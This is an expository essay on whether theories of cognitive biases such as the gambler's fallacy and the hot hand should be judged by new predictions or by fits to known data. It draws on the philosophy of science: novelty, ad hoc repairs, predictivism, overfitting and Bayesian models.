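# Should a theory of a cognitive bias be tested on predictions it was not built to explain?

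## Explaining a known bias and predicting something new

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. It pushes most people's errors in the same direction, unlike the random errors people make when guessing the length of a table. In the gambler's fallacy, for example, many people expect tails after a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, although the chance of another head is still one half. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described this error in 1796, and by the 1950s psychologists were measuring it in the laboratory.

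The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shaped the modern study of cognitive biases from the early 1970s on. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) restates their idea that a few mental shortcuts, called heuristics, lie behind many intuitive judgments. These shortcuts serve people well much of the time but mislead them in predictable ways. Many theories of this kind were developed after the errors they explain were known. A researcher who already knows which way people err can adjust an explanation until it fits, so its agreement with the known error is little evidence that it is true. This is the reason for the suggestion that psychologists should test such theories on something other than the errors they were built to explain.

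Describing a bias, naming it and explaining it are easy to confuse. A description reports a pattern, such as that fewer people bet on heads the longer a run of heads gets. Calling this the "gambler's fallacy" adds nothing to the description. An explanation gives a cause from which the pattern follows, perhaps a mental process or a habit learned from experience, and the conditions that trigger it. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, a critique of Kahneman and Tversky's programme, Gigerenzer (1996) recalls Molière's joke about the learned men who say that opium makes people sleepy because of its sleep-inducing properties. Explaining the gambler's fallacy by "a tendency to expect alternation" would likewise only restate the pattern, and would predict nothing beyond it.

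### One heuristic, two opposite beliefs

One of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics is representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a model, such as a stereotype of a person or an idea of how a fair coin behaves. In 1972 they used it to explain the gambler's fallacy. They argued that people expect even a short run of tosses to look balanced and well mixed, as chance does overall. After five heads in a row, a sixth head would make the sequence look even less like chance, while a tail would make it look more typical, so people expect a tail.

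In 1985 Tversky, now working with Thomas Gilovich and Robert Vallone, used the same heuristic to explain a belief that runs the other way. Basketball fans believe in the "hot hand": a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. The three researchers found no such dependence in the shooting records. Their explanation was that random sequences contain long runs, that people think chance would not produce them, and that fans who see one therefore conclude that something other than chance is at work. (Later statistical work found a bias in the original estimates, and the corrected figures point to real streaks. The hot-hand belief may be less of an error than it seemed, but the question of why people hold it stays the same.)

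Both explanations assume that people expect random sequences to have fewer long runs than they do. During a long run, the roulette player still believes that the wheel is random and expects the run to end, while the basketball fan stops believing that the shots are random and expects the run to continue. The notion of representativeness does not predict which of these will happen.

After four reds in a row, people might bet on black, bet on red, or ignore the run. Representativeness can explain either bet. Only ignoring the run would have counted against it, and even then a defender could answer that people had not used the heuristic. The premise about chance does make a specific prediction, which is that people will judge sequences that alternate too much to be more random than genuinely random ones. Several experiments found this. The result supports the claim about how people picture chance,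 but it leaves open which outcome they will expect after a run.

### Three senses of "new"

A theory accommodates data if it fits them and its makers used them to build or adjust it. It makes a new prediction if it implies something its makers did not use in this way, whether or not anyone already knew the fact. Philosophers have also defined novelty in other ways. Barnes (2008), in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a book on whether successful prediction deserves extra credit, lists temporal (new in time), heuristic (new in use) and theoretical (new against rivals) accounts of novelty.

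A fact is new in time if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. This is the oldest sense, and the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos both relied on it. A fact is new in use if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if people already knew it. Elie Zahar moved the discussion toward this sense in 1973, and John Worrall condensed the idea into a rule against using the same fact both to build a theory and to support it. A fact is new against rivals if the best competing theory gives no reason to expect it, a sense Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974.

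A fact can be old in one sense and new in another, as Mercury's orbit shows. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun moves forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915, so it was old in time. Zahar held that Einstein had not used it in constructing the theory, which makes it new in use. It was also new against rivals because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) puts it, it was no straightforward consequence of Newtonian mechanics. A fact can also be new in time but old in use, as when a scientist reworks his theory to yield a result that a rival theory predicts and nobody has yet observed.

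Carrier's *On Novel Facts* describes a problem with each sense of newness. Newness in time makes support for a theory depend on when a fact became known, so a fact well known in 1915 could not support Einstein's theory. Newness in use makes support depend on how the theorist arrived at the theory. Historians have variously traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion to the burning of diamonds, the release of gas from solids, the nature of acids and the weight that metals gain when heated. Each history gives the theory a different set of supporting facts, and two chemists who reached it by different routes would have different support for it. Newness against rivals avoids this dependence on biography, but Worrall pointed out another problem. If neither of two theories explains an awkward fact, the one whose supporters first adjust it to fit the fact gets the credit.

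The gambler's fallacy is not a new prediction of representativeness in any sense. Laplace had described it, Kahneman and Tversky set out to explain it, and the psychologist William Estes had already proposed in 1964 that it is a habit people bring with them from everyday life. The hot-hand belief played no part in the 1972 account, but it is not a new prediction either, because a new prediction must follow from the theory and the hot-hand belief does not follow from representativeness. It follows once one adds that fans stop attributing outcomes to chance when they see a run, and the obvious reason for adding that was the hot-hand belief itself.

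### Free parameters, auxiliary assumptions and ad hoc repairs

Theorists have two common ways of adjusting a theory to data. One is to set a free parameter, a number that the theory leaves open and that researchers fix by fitting data. Here is a toy model of the gambler's fallacy. Let *k* be the number of reds in a row so far, and let the probability that a person predicts another red be

P(*k*) = ½ − *d* × *k*

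where *d* is the free parameter. With *d* = 0.03, 47% of people predict red after one red and 35% after five. A researcher who chooses *d* to match one group of gamblers has accommodated that group. If she keeps the same *d* and applies it to a second group, she is making a new prediction, and it can fail.

How much the model rules out depends on what values *d* may take. If *d* must be positive, the hot-hand belief would refute the model. If *d* may also be negative or zero, the same formula fits gamblers who expect the run to end, fans who expect it to continue, and people who ignore it. Even then, no value of *d* fits the results of an experiment that Murray Jarvik published in 1951, in which people tended to predict the same outcome again after it had occurred once, but to switch to the other outcome as the run grew. We can work out these limits from a formula, but it is much harder to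 tell how many adjustable parts a verbal theory has.

Checking a theory for free parameters also avoids the need to find out which facts the theorist used to build it. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* distinguishes two versions of Worrall's account that readers usually treat as one. On the first, a fact supports a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. On the second, support depends on whether the theory contains a free parameter that someone could set to fit the fact. Schindler calls the two incompatible because the second ignores how the theory came about. The second is also much easier to check, because anyone can inspect the parameters of a published model.

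The other way is to change an auxiliary assumption, an extra assumption needed to get any prediction from a theory. To predict the position of Uranus, for example, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and also assumptions about how many planets there are and how heavy they are. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and replaced the assumption of seven planets with one that included an eighth. The new assumption told astronomers roughly where to look, and they found Neptune there. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, uses this as his model of a good repair and compares it with the usual story about ancient astronomy. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, which a simple circular orbit around the Earth cannot produce. Adding an epicycle, a smaller circle that rides on the larger one, produces the backward motion but, according to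 that story, gives no other prediction that anyone could check.

An assumption is ad hoc if a theorist adds it to save a theory from one awkward result and it has no other support and no further testable consequence. Wanting to save a theory does no harm by itself, since Adams and Leverrier had the same motive when they proposed Neptune. Popper's test is whether anyone can test the added assumption independently of the result that prompted it, and the assumption of Neptune met that standard. Popper's 1963 essay *Science as Falsification* describes the worry behind the test. His friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler because these seemed able to explain practically anything that happened in their fields, which Popper came to see as a weakness.

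Zahar distinguished three kinds of ad hocness. An assumption is ad hoc₁ if the repaired theory has no new consequences compared with the old one, which is Popper's complaint. It is ad hoc₂ if there are new consequences but observation has confirmed none of them, either because nobody has tested them or because they turned out false. It is ad hoc₃ if it clashes with the guiding ideas of the theory's research programme.

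The hot-hand explanation can be ad hoc in any of these senses, depending on how one words the repair. "People sometimes give up on chance when they see a run" is ad hoc₁, because "sometimes" rules out no result. "People give up on chance when the outcomes come from a person's skill" has many consequences, for darts and tennis as well as basketball, so it is ad hoc₂ only until someone checks them. Whether it is ad hoc₃ is open to dispute. It relies mostly on people's beliefs about skill and little on resemblance, which fits poorly with a programme that began by explaining errors through resemblance. Carrier notes that an assumption can stop being ad hoc as people notice its implications or confirm them.

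To decide whether a further consequence of a theory is different enough to count as independent, Carrier proposes treating a lawful relation between two measurable variables as a single fact. Torricelli's theory that the atmosphere has weight explained why pumps could not raise water beyond about ten metres. It also implied that the height of a liquid column depends on the liquid's density and on the altitude. Carrier counts these as three facts, and testing a fourth liquid or another mountain would not add another. By the same reasoning, repeating a coin-toss experiment with another class of students establishes the gambler's fallacy more firmly but gives no further support to any particular explanation of it.

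Scientists seem to think similarly. Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers, and all three groups linked how ad hoc an assumption is to whether it can be tested independently and how free its parameters are. Most respondents considered ad hoc assumptions second best, but only a minority would never allow one.

### Are the heuristics too vague to test?

Gigerenzer argues that representativeness and related heuristics "explain too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when a given heuristic operates or how, and too much because, after the fact, one or another of them will fit almost any result. His example concerns base rates, that is, how common something is in the population. When people give base rates too little weight, psychologists attribute the error to representativeness. When people give them too much weight, the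 same psychologists can say that people anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little from there. Gigerenzer writes that a theory can fail by being wrong or by being indeterminate, and he suspects that indeterminacy does more damage, because researchers can neither refute an indeterminate theory nor improve it.

Kahneman and Tversky reply that representativeness, like similarity, can be measured, so it needs no definition in advance. They point to experiments in which one group of people read a personality sketch and ranked several occupations or fields of study by how well the person fitted the stereotype of each. A second group ranked the same options by how probable they were for that person, and a third, with no sketch, ranked them by how common they were. The rankings by fit and by probability were nearly identical. The probability rankings did not move closer to the base rates even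 when the researchers told people that the sketches were unreliable.

Measuring resemblance separately works well for personality sketches. One group's ratings of resemblance predict another group's ratings of probability, and the prediction would have failed if people had paid attention to how common each occupation was. The method does not work for streaks. If people are asked how well five heads in a row represent a fair coin, they will say "badly", but that answer is equally compatible with betting on tails and with suspecting the coin. Predicting their response requires knowing which model they compare the sequence with, and measuring its fit to one model cannot establish that.

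In a postscript, Kahneman and Tversky add the more general defence that much good psychology would fail Gigerenzer's standard. Their example is the Gestalt rules of perception, which describe how people group shapes that are similar or that continue one another. These rules do not determine the grouping in every picture, and they have stayed in use longer than the early attempts to turn them into precise models. That is a fair reason to keep using a loose idea while its details are missing, but it does not make the hot-hand belief evidence for the idea.

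(The two sides also fought over the Linda problem, in which people rate a detailed description of a woman as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.)

### Saying in advance which belief appears

In 2004 the psychologists Peter Ayton and Ilan Fischer tried to supply the missing condition. They proposed that people expect streaks to continue when they see the outcomes as human performance, and to end when they see them as produced by an inanimate mechanism. They traced both expectations to experience. Many natural sequences resemble drawing from a finite stock without putting anything back. For example, the more carriages of a goods train have gone by, the nearer the last one must be. Human skill tends to run in streaks, and studies had found streaks in golf putting, darts and bowling.

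Their first experiment tested both expectations in the same people. Thirty-two students played 200 rounds of a simplified computer roulette in which the computer chose red or blue at random. Before each spin they predicted the colour and marked how confident they were. This produced two sequences with the same statistics: the colours and the student's record of right and wrong guesses. The longer a colour had run, the less often students predicted it again, which is the gambler's fallacy. The longer their run of correct guesses, the more confident they became about the next one, though among students asked to forecast rather than to gamble, confidence slipped back after five. Runs of wrong guesses lowered confidence. An account that refers only to how people picture chance cannot explain why they responded in opposite ways to two statistically identical sequences.

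A choice of colour and a confidence rating are different kinds of answer, so the contrast might come from the measure. In the second experiment, 33 other students therefore gave the same kind of answer throughout. They saw sequences made up of two symbols, some streaky and some alternating rapidly, and judged which of two sources had produced each one: a basketball player or a coin, a football team or a roulette wheel, a tennis player's serves or a die. They tended to assign the streaky sequences to people and the alternating ones to devices. The trend was clearest for basketball and the coin, and weak for football and roulette.

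These results are better candidates for new predictions than the hot-hand belief was for representativeness. Ayton and Fischer knew about roulette players and basketball fans when they framed their proposal, so it accommodates those two facts. But representativeness gave no reason to expect people's confidence in their guesses at a random wheel to follow the opposite pattern from their choice of colours. This finding was not entirely new, since a study of casino gamblers had already found them betting more after a win. Had confidence stayed flat, a defender of the proposal could also have said that guessing the colour of a random wheel takes no skill and so is not really a performance. Ayton and Fischer concede that in a very general sense some representativeness explanation is inevitable, because people surely compare what they see with what they have met before. On that reading, they added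 to Kahneman and Tversky's account by specifying which past experience people compare a sequence with.

Burns and Corpus (2004), in *Randomness and inductions from streaks*, instead drew the boundary by how random a process seems to people, regardless of who or what is behind it. Their participants expected runs to continue in scenarios they judged non-random and to end in scenarios they judged random. The two proposals make the same predictions for a coin and a basketball player. They differ for a person drawing lots blindfold or a machine that people believe to be faulty, so those cases could decide between them. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, asked people to describe for themselves what might have produced a sequence. The answers included chance mechanisms, human performance and two further categories. The 2004 proposal that separates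 chance mechanisms from human performance makes no prediction about the other two.

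## Does it matter that a theory was built to fit the data?

Ayton and Fischer designed their proposal to fit roulette players and basketball fans. They did not design it to fit the students' confidence in their own guesses, so it seems natural to give the proposal more credit for getting that right. Predictivism holds more generally that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. Philosophers have argued about this view since the 1840s.

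The debate began over hypotheses about unobservable things, which scientists accepted because they explained observations. Critics objected that a clever theorist can adjust such a hypothesis to fit any data. William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath who wrote on scientific method, replied that some of these hypotheses also lead to surprising predictions. He argued that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising fact by luck, so one that does must be true. John Stuart Mill wrote that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them any weight.

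Whewell's conclusion was too strong, because a false theory can have true consequences, including surprising ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics cite Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy as an example. But a predictivist needs only the weaker claim that a correct prediction counts for more than an equally good fit to facts the theorist had already used.

### Facts with no chance of refuting the theory

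In 1984 Ronald Giere defended the extreme view that facts give no support to a theory built to fit them. He argued that facts support a hypothesis only if they had some chance of refuting it. If a theorist used the facts to build the hypothesis, it was bound to fit them, so they had no chance of refuting it and cannot support it. Philosophers call this conclusion the null-support thesis.

Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 620 of the draws are black. She then proposes that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. She built this hypothesis from the draws, so it was bound to fit them, but they still support it very well, by the same reasoning that pollsters use.

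Howson traced Giere's mistake to the idea that facts have a "chance" of refuting anything. Either 620 black draws contradict the hypothesis or they do not, but an experiment can have a chance of refuting it because the experiment can turn out in different ways. The thousand draws might have produced 400 black tickets, which would have counted heavily against the hypothesis that "between 59% and 65%" of the tickets were black.

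Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found an ambiguity in the second step of the argument. A hypothesis built from data will fit them no matter what, but this can mean "whatever the data turn out to be" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". Only the first is correct, and Giere's conclusion needs the second. In Mayo's example, someone averages one class's scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gets, say, 1,080, and proposes that the class's mean score is 1,080. Any list of scores would have yielded some hypothesis that fitted it. But if the true mean were 1,150, the hypothesis "1,080" would not fit the list. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet it has passed about as strict a test as one could devise.

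Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that the null-support thesis also has an odd consequence. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted a long series of results, and its makers then modify it to cover one more result while keeping its fit with all the others. According to the thesis, nothing supports the modified theory, because it was designed to fit every result, while the less adequate original keeps all its support. Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that most predictivists now reject the thesis, agreeing that accommodated evidence gives some support and claiming only that predicted evidence gives more.

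In the urn and exam examples, nobody doubts the background assumptions, and the only unknown is a number, which can be estimated from the data. With a theory of a cognitive bias, people usually dispute the background assumptions. In the toy model of the gambler's fallacy, the chance that someone predicts another red falls by a fixed amount, *d*, with each red in the run. One group's choices can establish *d* about as firmly as the draws establish the share of black tickets, but only if the chance falls by the same amount each time. The choices also don't show why it falls.

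### The same theory, whoever built it

A more general objection applies to every form of predictivism. Two people can arrive at the same theory, one before seeing the data and one after. The theory and the evidence are the same in both cases, so many philosophers conclude that the support must be the same too. *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (Syrjänen, 2022), a dissertation that rejects the special value of new predictions, describes a related conflict. We normally think that people should use all the evidence they have, but predictivism seems to reward a theorist for not looking at some of it.

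In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes explained why predicting data seems to support a hypothesis more than fitting data already known. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before the data come in usually has a reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge. Someone who proposes a hypothesis merely to fit the data may have no other reason for it. The first hypothesis is then better supported, because it has the earlier reason as well as the data. Keynes held that if the early hypothesis was only a guess, coming first adds nothing to its value.

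Howson put the same idea in terms of probabilities. In an invented example, an experiment has ten possible outcomes, and two rival theories each have a probability of 0.3 beforehand. The first theory implies outcome four. The second has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, each of which implies a different outcome. The result is outcome four, so supporters of the second theory set its parameter to the matching value. But that version had a probability of only 0.03 before the experiment, because the 0.3 was spread over ten versions. The result raises the probability of the first theory and of the fitted version by the same factor, so the first ends up ten times as probable as the fitted version.

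The calculation doesn't depend on when a theory was proposed or who proposed it. If the second group had guessed the right value before the experiment, with no reason for choosing it, their version would still have started at 0.03. Howson concluded that evidence a hypothesis was built to fit usually supports it as well as evidence it predicted, though he allowed some exceptions. Hudson (2006) finds Howson's case for those exceptions weak.

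Eric Barnes uses Keynes's point to defend prediction. A scientist who endorses a theory without relying on the data it predicts must be relying on other beliefs, and a successful prediction supports those beliefs as well as the theory. Such predictions are useful when a theorist's background beliefs are hard to inspect, as they often are with verbal theories in psychology.

### Ninety-nine coin tosses

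Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment is the best-known argument on the other side. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which give an irregular mix of heads and tails, then recites the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses before the first one, ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. Both assert the same hypothesis about the 100 tosses, and both have the same 99 results as evidence. Yet Maher thought most people would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss far more.

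He explained this by arguing that the correct forecasts are evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Suppose we had initially put the chance that she has a reliable method at one in a trillion. After 99 correct forecasts, the odds that she has one are still about 6 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor. The person who recited the results has shown only that she can remember them.

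In 2001, Marc Lange changed Maher's story so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both people forecast that the hundredth will continue the pattern. One person still predicted the 99 tosses and the other still accommodated them, but their forecasts now seem about equally credible. Lange concluded that our reaction to Maher's story depends on whether the sequence looks like an arbitrary conjunction, a string of unconnected claims in which confirming some gives no support to the rest. An irregular sequence looks like one until someone forecasts it correctly, which makes us suspect a connection we have not noticed. In the alternating sequence, the connection is obvious whether or not anyone predicted the tosses.

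The 1985 explanation of the hot hand has a similar weakness. It makes one claim about how people picture chance and another about when fans stop believing in chance, and the evidence for the first doesn't support the second. We can see this from the theory itself, without knowing when anyone proposed either claim.

Schindler notes another limit to such examples. Coin tosses are normally unpredictable, but the phenomena that scientific theories deal with are not inherently so. Correctly predicting 99 tosses is therefore far stronger evidence of a hidden method than an ordinary successful prediction in science would be.

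### What a successful prediction may be a sign of

Maher and Lange both defend weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that counts in a theory's favour. Strong predictivists hold that predicted evidence is better in itself. Few philosophers now accept the strong view, though Roger White has defended a version of it. He compares the theorist to an archer. If she did not design her theory to fit the data, its fit suggests that she aims well at the truth, but if she did, the fit is no evidence of her aim. White argues that knowing whether a theory was designed to fit the data would remain useful even to scientists who knew all the available evidence, because they still could not be sure how reliable their own methods were.

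Peter Lipton argues that accommodation matters because it gives people a motive to fudge. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A scientist who knows what result she needs may force her theory to fit it in this way. She cannot do this when predicting an unknown result, because she does not know what the theory has to fit.

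Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of how well an assumption fits with the rest of a theory, especially when they need the assumption themselves. If so, inspecting a proposal may not be enough to spot an absurdity such as negative weight, and it helps to know whether the theorist had seen the result. This worry seems reasonable for verbal theories of bias, which have many places where a small change of meaning can turn a failure into a success.

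For John Worrall, whether data can support a theory built to fit them depends on the theory's logic. Sodium light passing through two slits produces bright and dark bands, and a physicist who accepts the wave theory can use their spacing to work out the light's wavelength. The bands then support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave, which the bands themselves don't provide. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory. Similarly, in the toy model, if the *d* taken from one group of gamblers also fits a second group, that result supports the straight-line formula itself.

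Mayo asks how severe a test the hypothesis has passed. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. Predictions often provide severe tests because a surprising result is unlikely unless the theory is true, but the exam scores show that accommodation can too. Her account also explains why it can be dangerous to build a hypothesis by searching through data. One study compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several strong correlations. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated pairs, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so a hypothesis picked out by such a search has passed a very weak test.

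In the exam example the procedure almost never leads to a false hypothesis, while in the infant study it often would. Hitchcock and Sober, two philosophers of science, object that Mayo uses different definitions of severity in the two cases. She replies that both definitions express the same idea.

Douglas and Magnus think that prediction can be a sign of several of these things, and no single one explains its value in every case. They ask readers to imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly claims to have predicted it. Most people feel that she has overstated the support for her theory, but if accommodation were always as good as prediction, her lie would make no difference to that support.

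### Penny, Annie and the Akaike score

Overfitting means fitting the chance features of a data set so closely that predictions for other data get worse. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, including points misplaced by measurement error, but it will then miss most new points. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is defective only when the theorist's method does not guard against overfitting.

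Their two characters, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, end up with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and then accurately predicted the rest. Annie had all the data before she proposed her theory. The question is whether we should expect Penny's theory to predict future data better than Annie's.

If we can inspect both theories, there is a way to estimate this without asking who predicted what. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to correct a model's fit for its flexibility:

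score = log-likelihood − *k*

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its free parameters take their best-fitting values. It is usually negative, and the closer it is to zero, the better the fit. *k* is the number of free parameters. Under certain assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data of the same kind.

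Suppose Penny's model has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −50, while Annie's has six parameters and a log-likelihood of −48. Annie's model fits better, making the data about seven times as probable as Penny's does. Subtracting the number of parameters from the log-likelihood gives Penny's model a score of −50 − 2 = −52 and Annie's a score of −48 − 6 = −54. Annie's four extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by only two, about what one would expect from fitting noise. Annie's model would have needed a log-likelihood above −46 to beat Penny's score.

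Once we have both theories' scores, learning that Penny predicted some of the data adds nothing. It also adds nothing if she and Annie propose the same theory, or if the risk of overfitting is negligible. Hitchcock and Sober illustrate negligible risk with a woman who lays a tape measure along her desk, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Prediction becomes informative when we do not know what the theories say or how Penny and Annie arrived at them. Penny's success is then evidence that she did not overfit the first part of the data, whereas Annie's good fit could be the result of overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often real science resembles each case.

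Douglas and Magnus argue that the Akaike score cannot fully replace prediction. It applies only under certain assumptions, and it deals with finding the underlying pattern in scattered data, not with explaining that pattern. Two theories of the gambler's fallacy might give different explanations for the same straight line, with the same *d*. Their Akaike scores would be identical, and only a further prediction on which they disagree could distinguish between them.

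Counting parameters is not a universal guide either. *Model Selection*, a chapter on the Akaike method, argues that simplicity is not a general sign of truth, and that appeals to it rely on background facts about the case. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. This seems paradoxical only if we expect simpler models to predict better.

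### Where accommodation does better

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because the data are less likely to have been doctored. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to find what she predicted. She may invent results, drop awkward ones or deceive herself. The French physicist René Blondlot seems to have deceived himself in 1903, when he reported a new kind of radiation, "N-rays", that did not exist. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing its effects. A scientist who gathers data before she has a hypothesis has no such motive, because she can choose a hypothesis that fits the data.

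For example, suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. If we are 95% sure that accommodated data are accurate, the probability of the hypothesis is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. If we are only 85% sure that predicted data are accurate, it is 0.71. Dellsén does not claim that this advantage of accommodation always outweighs the benefits of prediction, and he thinks a scientific community needs people who work in both ways. The risk he describes also depends on who collects the data, because a researcher who tests a rival's prediction has no motive to make it succeed.

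Syrjänen goes further and argues that novelty has no general or substantial advantage. In his view, prediction has problems that offset those of accommodation, and where it has a modest advantage, more accommodated evidence can often make up for it. He also doubts that a new success shows a theory to be true, because many scientists compete over a long time to produce such successes. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one should get all ten right. Anyone who heard only about that person would be as impressed as Maher's observers, even though the guesses were right by luck.

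He proposes that we look at how a theory performs, whatever its history, and names four "predictive virtues". Roughly, these are veridicality (whether its predictions are true), specificity (how precise they are), scope (how much they cover) and counterfactual depth (how far they extend to circumstances other than the actual ones). A vague theory that covers a great deal, which is how Gigerenzer describes representativeness, would do badly on specificity even if all its predictions came true.

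### What scientists and other people prefer

Scientists disagree about whether correctly predicting new phenomena supports a theory more than explaining known ones. In Schindler's survey, 54.7% of natural scientists and the same percentage of philosophers favoured predictions, compared with 36.4% of social scientists. Another 42.5% of the social scientists thought the two count equally, and 21.1% preferred the explanation of known facts. Schindler asked about evidence in general and did not specify whether the explanations of known facts were ad hoc, so we cannot tell from the answers how respondents would judge a particular theory.

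Historical cases have not settled the question either. Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a bright spot should appear in the centre of the shadow of a small disc, and experimenters found it. Worrall argues that scientists at the time nevertheless paid more attention to the theory's account of the long-known bands of light beside a straight edge, which the rival theory had struggled to explain. Historians also disagree about how much Mendeleev's successful predictions of new elements helped his periodic table gain acceptance. Douglas and Magnus point out that in many famous cases a theory offered a striking prediction and an elegant account of known facts at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one persuaded people.

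Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, put the question to 101 members of the public. Participants read about two doctors who hear the same patient's symptoms. One diagnoses a disease and then correctly predicts which three of 20 routine tests will come back positive. The other sees the same results before diagnosing a different disease. Participants rated the diagnosis made before the results as slightly more probable, but the difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests. They also rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and that difference was significant on both statistical tests. When they explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured the diagnosis made before the results, 13 favoured the one made after and 59 had no preference, often because both doctors had the same evidence. Some of the 13 suspected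 the predicting doctor of looking for confirmation, although the tests were routine and neither doctor controlled them.

### Three facts that a good fit leaves out

Psychologists often publish a model with a graph showing how closely it fits their data. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argued that such a graph is no reason to believe the model until readers also know how flexible it is, how variable the data are, and how likely other outcomes were.

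The toy model shows why each of them matters. If *d* may take any value, the formula is so flexible that a good fit is weak evidence for it. Variability depends partly on how many people took part. If seven people in a group of 20 (35%) predict red after five reds, the true figure for people in general could easily be 20% or 50%. Data this imprecise rule out very little. Finally, we need to know whether a result the model cannot fit was ever likely, and Jarvik's experiment shows that it was.

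A theorist can work out what her theory rules out before or after she sees the data, so an old result can be a strict test if the theory could easily have conflicted with it. Roberts and Pashler recommend working out which results a theory excludes and then checking whether any of them were plausible. They also searched the history of psychology for a theory that was supported mainly by good fits and later led to demonstrable progress, and found none.

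Rodgers and Rowe replied with six theories that they thought met the description, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that the examples from outside psychology were good practice, because anyone could see what those theories ruled out and how the data might have contradicted them. They judged the three psychological examples to be flawed in various ways. Kepler built his laws to fit observations that Tycho Brahe had already made, so his example shows that accommodation can provide strong support. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus allows a planet very few paths, and Brahe's observations could easily have fit none of them.

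### Just-so stories about a rational mind

The same worry about flexibility applies to explanations that make people look rational. Bayes's rule gives how strongly to believe a hypothesis after new evidence. It combines the prior, which is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, with the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Many psychologists explain judgments by showing that they follow from Bayes's rule, given some assumptions about what people believe and want. An apparent bias can then turn out to be a sensible answer to a slightly different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask.

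Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, illustrate Bayes' rule with a blood test for a cancer that affects one person in 200. The test detects 99.5% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A person who tests positive has only a 33% chance of having the disease, because false alarms outnumber detected cancers. Yet in an older study of a similar medical problem, 95 of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the likelihood, which in this example is 99.5%.

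Psychologists usually call this error base-rate neglect. A theorist who wanted to defend the doctors could change the prior. If two thirds of the people who take the test have cancer, the correct answer is 99.5%. The theorist might add that a high prior is reasonable because doctors mostly test patients who already have symptoms. This invented repair makes the error disappear, but the same method could justify almost any answer, because each answer has a prior that makes it correct.

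Bowers and Davis complain that researchers have done this on a large scale. They describe Bayesian models in several areas whose makers chose the priors, the likelihoods or the values people place on outcomes after seeing the data. They suspect that if the data had been different, somebody would have built a different model and still concluded that the mind is close to optimal. They add that researchers seldom compare such models with simpler rivals that assume only that people are fairly good at the task. Both kinds of model predict fairly good performance, so evidence of it cannot decide between them. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds two related problems, in how researchers choose which tasks to model and which model to use for each task.

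In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that critics who make this charge confuse models with frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, so experiments can refute it. A framework, such as the theory of evolution or the idea that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, is a set of tools for making models. No single result can refute a framework, so scientists judge it by whether it keeps producing models with new predictions that experiments confirm, or only models that need constant patching.

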